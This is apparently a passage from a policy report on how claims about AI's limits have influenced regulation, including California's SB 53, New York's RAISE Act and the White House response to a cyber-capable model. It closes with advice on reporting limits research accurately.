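Official bodies mostly treat hallucination as a practical fault. Experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepare the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence, for governments. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the second edition, hallucinations had "become less common". A proof that hallucinations are inevitable could not establish whether their rate had fallen. Courts have likewise reacted to incidents. In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales warned lawyers about AI-generated citations after a case in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

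### Reassurance and alarm from the same limit

Even a policymaker who believed every claim that AI cannot do something would not necessarily regulate less. The table shows how each claim could plausibly affect concern about different harms, but nobody has measured these effects.

| Claim | Concern it could reduce | Concern it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is intractable | Losing control of AI that outperforms people | Wasting public money on AGI |
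| Language models must hallucinate | Attackers getting reliable expert advice | Invented facts in medical notes and court filings |
| Agents cannot do complex tasks | Automated cyberattacks and mass job losses | Agents deciding benefit claims unsupervised |
| Reasoning collapses on larger problems | AI carrying out long plans of its own | Weapons that pass small tests and fail in battle |
| Nobody can contain a superintelligence | None | Losing control of powerful AI |

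Many sceptics about AGI want more regulation. In May 2023, Marcus asked a US Senate subcommittee for stronger oversight of AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) doubt the value of debating superintelligence and want governments to concentrate on holding companies accountable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further and argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems do harm.

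If AI Now is right, debunking AGI would make governments act sooner on present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are some evidence against this, since headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms. But the experiments tested the public. Governments have limited staff and legislative time, so one subject could crowd out another in policy even if it does not in people's minds. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes a similar argument. It cites signs that progress had slowed, accepts that extreme risks are possible, and recommends dealing with more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources.

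Doubts about the date of AGI can also be a reason to prepare well. An article in Lawfare criticizes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, that would leave only about three years before AGI. It argues that so short a schedule could let governments justify almost anything, such as nationalizing laboratories or banning some large models, and would leave no time to develop new safety methods. The article treats the obstacles to AGI as giving policymakers time to prepare, which is a much better use of an argument about AI's limits than Krishnan's.

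### Deciding before the evidence is in

The International AI Safety Report describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI can change faster than researchers can study it. Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, harm may occur before any rules are in place.

Claims that dangerous AI is impossible appeal to policymakers because they seem to remove the dilemma of whether to regulate now or wait. If dangerous AI can never exist, waiting does no harm. A claim that it is unlikely, or some years away, is a much weaker reason to wait, and how strong a reason depends on how burdensome the rule would be.

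Suppose a dangerous system would do $2 billion of damage if it arrived next year, and either of two rules would prevent all of it. A reporting rule that costs $10 million is worth having if the chance of arrival is above 0.5%, so an official who lowers their estimate from 20% to 5% after seeing GPT-5 should still support it. A stricter rule that costs $300 million is worth having only if the chance is above 15%, so the same official should stop supporting it. Real decisions are harder, because nobody knows these figures and few rules prevent all the damage. But the case for a cheap precaution depends less on the dispute about AGI than the case for an expensive one does.

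Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that moving one's central estimate for AGI from 6 years away to 15 makes little difference to what anyone should do. But he thinks plans should change substantially if the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another way to act without settling the dispute. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organizations will adapt more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

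Secure software and well-prepared hospitals would help against human attackers as well as AI, so this advice is sound whether AGI is near or far. It is a less complete answer to the risk of losing control of an AI system, because resilience might not be enough. People who think that risk is substantial will want restrictions on the systems themselves, and the case for such restrictions depends partly on what AI can become.

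### State laws

Several governments acted while the best-known limits claims were in the news.

| Date | Claim in the news | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Radboud University's release calls AGI "impossible" | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill |
| June 2025 | Apple's puzzle paper | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| August–September 2025 | Sacks and Krishnan dismiss fears of AGI | California's governor signs a new bill, SB 53 |
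| January 2026 | WIRED covers *Hallucination Stations* | SB 53 takes effect |

The 2024 veto of SB 1047 is the only case in the table where a claim about AI's limits might have made action seem less urgent, but Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report found growing evidence that AI models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and it became the basis for SB 53. Evidence of what models could do therefore influenced California's law more than arguments about their limits did.

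SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents.

Lobbying pressure on the RAISE Act is better documented than pressure from any claim about what AI cannot do. In August 2025 Transformer reported that lobbyists were spending $41,000 a month to defeat the bill, and that investors and technology executives had launched a campaign network with over $100 million to discourage AI regulation. The final law sets the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, down from $10 million in the legislature's version. Lobbying may explain the reduction, though the governor also wanted to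 bring the law closer to California's.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI," July 2026). Demonstrated capabilities may have prompted the law, since it came a few months after a new model had alarmed the White House, but legislators may simply have been building on the laws in California and New York.

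Claims about AI's limits did not prevent these laws from passing, but they may have made the laws less strict or delayed them.

Concern about harm to children, which had nothing to do with AGI, also led American politicians to act. In August 2025, parents sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old child, who had held long conversations with ChatGPT, died by suicide. That same week, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies to put child safety first. Transformer also attributed the only federal AI law then in force, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, largely to concern for children.

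### Mythos and the White House

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of companies access to a model called Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, but the White House asked it not to, as the Wall Street Journal reported and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discussed. Meanwhile the National Security Agency began using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

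Officials then discussed a formal government review of new models before release, similar to the policy that Trump had revoked. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Trump later signed an executive order with a 30-day review period. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who called this a "reasonable compromise".

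The administration that had dismissed safety concerns a year earlier changed course soon after seeing what Mythos could do. This is the strongest evidence that demonstrated capabilities influenced a government more than arguments about limits did. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also attributes the change to Mythos.

The administration also faced other pressures. The White House said it was worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more companies. It was also fighting Anthropic in court over military use of the company's models. Public anger about data centres was setting the administration against some of its own voters. But fear of cyberattacks better explains a review of every leading company's models than any of these pressures does.

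The change also happened without agreement on whether AGI is possible, because a model doesn't need general intelligence to break into computers. The International AI Safety Report had already described an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams at a large hacking contest in 2025. That result prompted far less government action than Mythos did, perhaps because Mythos threatened software that governments depend on.

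Sacks left his post as AI adviser for a seat on a presidential science council, and Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of June. The Jerusalem Post reported that Krishnan gave no reason, so his departure is not evidence that he changed his mind about AGI.

Sacks continued to oppose regulation. In August 2026 he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the agencies that license American drivers, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei replied to another critic that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology and serves the companies it is meant to restrain, while many other people see it as a check on corporate power. He considered both views too simple. People who disagree about regulation in general would probably still disagree about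 AI rules even if they agreed on when AGI will arrive.

### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI", published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to Ball, most people in the Trump administration had considered this possibility overblown fifteen months earlier.

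Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. His speech came ten days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the timing alone doesn't show that the proof prompted it. His stated reason was what AI might soon do, and limits on what AI can do played no evident part in it.

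Burnham has been slower to legislate at home. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but he indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation", December 2026).

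## How to report a limits result

Officials who write rules for AI rarely have time to check a proof or rerun an experiment, so they depend on what researchers, press offices and journalists tell them. Many overstated claims began when somebody left out a condition, and a few routine checks would have caught others before publication.

### What authors should state

The abstract of a limits paper should let a reader work out whether the limit applies to a particular system. It therefore needs to state:

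- the machine, and whether it may use tools
- its resources, such as time, memory or the number of tokens it may write
- the inputs, which may be the worst case, typical cases or one particular test
- what counts as success
- any unproved assumption

A small change in a result's assumptions can reverse it, as Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) shows. Suppose a transformer has to output immediately whether more than half the symbols in a string are 1s. If it stores each number in its computation with a fixed number of bits, it must fail on some long strings. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the string's length, a suitable transformer can succeed at any length. The two assumptions look much the same in practice, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, but "transformers cannot recognise a majority" is a theorem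 only under the first.

Authors should also name the known ways around the limit, which they usually know better than their readers do. A model may be able to write more steps, use a tool or abstain, or a different architecture may avoid the problem. The abstract by Merrill and Sabharwal is a good example. It specifies transformers that answer immediately, names some problems they cannot solve, and explains how much chains of thought of different lengths help. But its first sentence calls those problems "provably unsolvable" for such transformers, and the conjecture this depends on appears only later.

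Authors should say what observation would show that their claim is too wide. An observation can't refute a valid theorem, but it can show that the theorem doesn't cover a system people thought it covered. For an experiment, authors can commit in advance to narrowing their claim if a particular result appears. Apple's researchers could have written that they would stop calling the barrier fundamental if a model solved ten discs by working one move at a time. A small model later solved 20 discs that way.

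### Tests to run before publication

Researchers who prove a limit on AI should check whether the same argument rules out something that people or machines already do. Guerzhoy did this for the Ingenia theorem, using ImageNet as the example. The check takes no advanced mathematics, only replacing the subject of the proof with a solved problem and looking for a step that no longer works. If every step still works, either the proof is wrong or it is about something other than its stated subject.

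Researchers should first check that every test item has a solution, since some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles may not have had one. An ordinary program can often generate a correct answer to each item. Researchers can then run those answers through the marking software to see whether it accepts them, and count their tokens to see whether they fit within the model's output limit.

Some models will still reach the token limit before giving a final answer, because they write long explanations first. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) counts such cases separately from wrong answers. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, three Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 attempts at mathematics problems, and two DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. When the limit was 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models never ran out, and three of the five previously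 unfinished answers were correct and two were wrong. At the lower limit, an accuracy score alone would have counted all five as the same kind of failure.

Marking can also mislead. In the same experiment, automatic marking put the DeepSeek models about eight percentage points behind Qwen. After three AI judges rechecked some of the rejected answers, DeepSeek was about seven points ahead. The judges rechecked 70 of DeepSeek's answers but only 24 of Qwen's, so the reversal doesn't show which models were better. Authors should therefore read a sample of the answers their software rejects, and sample every model equally.

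Any comparison of AI with people should test both under the same conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "the dogs that the boy next door walks are". The people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received none. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

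Researchers seldom report enough to reveal such a mismatch. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human result for comparison, and only one of those stated a time limit for the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for details of how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. If there was no human comparison, it calls for the reason. Researchers who report a limit could adopt this list almost unchanged.

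Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, also asks researchers who report a failure to make clear what kind of model failed, whether much better models existed, and whether the test was designed to trick that model. The last point matters because some researchers build tests by keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong. A model that errs once in a thousand questions would score zero on a test made from its own errors.

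The age of the model matters because analysis takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models, and found that they were typically published nearly three years after the model's release. Readers then compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. For example, a 2017 paper showed that adding misleading sentences to a reading test confused the best systems. The top system it studied scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version. A 2019 model scored 69, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

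### When to call a limit fundamental

Lawrence Chan, who reproduced Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, wants three things from anyone who claims that language models have a fundamental limit:

1. The evidence should be a strong trend across many results, or a theorem that applies to real models. A few toy problems are not enough.
2. The critique should deal with the abilities that make people expect so much of language models, such as writing code and acting as agents. It should explain why the limit hasn't prevented these and why it will matter later.
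3. It should give a reason to think the limit will survive further progress and researchers' efforts to overcome it.

The third demand is the hardest to meet, because many past failures disappeared as models grew and researchers worked on the problems. In 2020, for example, GPT-3 usually got the wrong answer when multiplying two two-digit numbers. Chan says he would be persuaded by, for example, a finding that models' reliability had stopped improving far below the human level.

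These demands are reasonable for a paper that calls a limit "fundamental" but too strict for limits papers in general. A hospital choosing software this year needs to know how often today's models leave symptoms out of clinical notes, whether or not the fault will last. The limit on what a transformer can do in a single pass comes close to meeting all three demands. It rests on a theorem (and a widely believed conjecture), it holds for any fixed number of layers, and chains of thought explain why models succeed anyway.

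### Rewriting "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka write in their abstract that, beyond a certain task complexity, language models "are incapable of carrying out computational and agentic tasks or verifying their accuracy". The table compares what the paper specifies with what a correct statement would need.

| | In the paper | In a correct statement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Language models and agents built on them | A language model working alone |
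| Resources | The computation for one token | The computation for the whole answer |
| Inputs | Any prompt containing a hard enough task | The hardest cases of the task |
| Success | A correct answer, properly worked out | A correct answer in every case |
| Unproved assumption | That the example tasks have no faster method | None, if someone has proved how much work the task needs |
| Ways around | Mentioned only in the discussion | More tokens, or code |

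An accurate version of the abstract's claim could read:

> A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for a prompt of a given length and a capped answer. On its own, it must fail on some cases of any problem that needs more computation, but it can get around this limit by writing a longer answer or running code.

This sentence is about twice as long as the original and much less surprising, since the same is true of any computer with limited time. A paper that proved only this would hardly be worth publishing. Measurements could make it worth reading, such as the matrix size at which a named model starts to make mistakes when it multiplies without code, and how many tokens it uses at each size.

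A report could also describe a test of the wider claim about agents. In this test, a prompt of 100 tokens asks an agent to add up a file of 100 million numbers. Any method has to read every number, so the task takes at least 100 million steps. By the paper's formula, a model as wide as the Llama model it tested performs about 31 million operations on such a prompt. If the agent writes a line of code and gets the right total, the limit does not apply to agents that can run code.

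Landymore's article was headlined "AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds". A better headline would be "Why AI Agents Need a Calculator: Language Models Can Only Work Out So Much Alone". It is only slightly longer, and readers would still learn about a limit, along with a way around it that they could use. "Paper Finds Bound on Language Model Computation" would leave out that practical information.

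### Press offices and journalists

A press office can avoid much of the overstatement by keeping the article's own wording. Radboud's release replaced "intractable" with "impossible", and a scientist approving a release should check for such substitutions. The result's most important condition belongs in the headline or the first paragraph, because many readers will read no further.

Journalists can ask the author whether the limit applies to the products people use, and what a system would have to do to disprove the claim. Vishal Sikka's remark that other components can overcome a language model's limits should have come near the top of any article about his paper. An outside expert is most useful if they have checked the proof or the test items. Someone known for sharing the authors' opinion is less likely to look for flaws.

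### Do caveats cost attention or trust?

A randomized trial of 312 health press releases found no clear evidence that suggesting caveats reduced news coverage, which may reassure press officers who worry that a careful release will be ignored. Adams and colleagues suggested explicit caveats for about half of the releases, for example that an observational study could not show that wine had caused a higher risk of cancer. News outlets covered 53% of the releases that received these suggestions and 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

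The suggestions had little measurable effect on the stories. Such a caveat appeared in 15% of them, against 10% in the other groups. When the researchers compared releases by their final wording, those with a caveat got more coverage, 66% against 52%. This comparison was not randomized, so it doesn't show that caveats attract journalists. But fewer than 1% of stories carried a caveat when the release had none, which suggests that journalists almost never add one the press office left out.

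Researchers may still be tempted to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases got slightly more coverage, though the difference may have been due to chance. "Hallucination Stations" got little attention until one of its authors used stronger words in an interview. That is only one case, but health trials cannot rule out that bold claims spread further in AI.

The effect on trust depends on how the communicator expresses the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives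 the combined effects in standard deviations, compared with seeing the figure alone.

| | With a numerical range | With a statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | About 0 | −0.21 |

The researchers then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Each reader saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, giving the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

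In a larger experiment, with 10,519 people and statistics about COVID-19, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also found that a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). But averages can hide some readers' hostile reactions. In earlier American studies, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

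None of these experiments tested a condition such as "if the model may not use tools". A condition describes where a claim applies, whereas the numerical ranges in the experiments described how far off a figure might be. A vague warning that "the result has limitations" resembles the wording that reduced trust most. A precise condition, such as "tested in spring 2025, without tools, on answers of up to 64,000 tokens", may reduce trust less, but this would need testing. If it does lower trust in the broad claim, that is reasonable, because the broad claim deserves less trust.

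### Strong claims as an answer to hype

Some researchers might object that careful wording lets companies dominate public discussion, because companies advertise their products without listing assumptions. If a company tells the public that agents can do anyone's job, a sentence about capped answers will have little influence by comparison.

Bowman agrees that hype does harm but thinks understating what models can do is a poor remedy. Suppose a firm uses a biased program to screen job applications and finds that it saves time. A researcher tells the firm that such programs don't understand language at all. The firm can see that the program works for its purposes, so when the researcher then warns, correctly, that the program discriminates, the firm has little reason to believe it. Bowman argues this without measuring how often it happens. The argument is stronger for people who use AI every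 day than for those who only read about it.

A company can also rebut an overstated limit with one successful demonstration, whereas a measured failure is much harder to dismiss. Bowman cites four papers that disputed researchers' 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human parity. The papers examined the evidence for the claim and didn't have to argue that machines could never translate. Similarly, if a company says agents can replace its customers' staff, a buyer can respond by asking about the finding that the best agent in November 2026 still failed on more than half of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Nobody has to withdraw that finding when the next model does better.

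### Using a limits paper in policy

A policy adviser should treat a new limits paper as evidence about a particular system at a particular date. In a note to a minister, the adviser might write that a team tested five reasoning models in 2025, without tools, on four puzzles. The adviser should also record whether anyone has repeated the test on current models, and set a date to check again. A theorem doesn't go out of date in the same way, but the systems it covers may fall out of use, and someone may refute a conjecture it depends on.

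The adviser should then ask which decision would change if the claim were wrong. Landymore reports that Vishal Sikka agreed people should forget about AI agents running nuclear power plants. A regulator can refuse to let agents run a plant unsupervised because nobody has shown that they are reliable enough, and that reason holds even if Sikka's theorem is wrong. But an official might propose to exempt agents from tests of whether they can carry out cyberattacks, citing the theorem as proof that they cannot do complex tasks. If the claim is wrong, the exemption could leave a dangerous system undetected, so the official should have current agents tested, with their tools switched on, before granting it.
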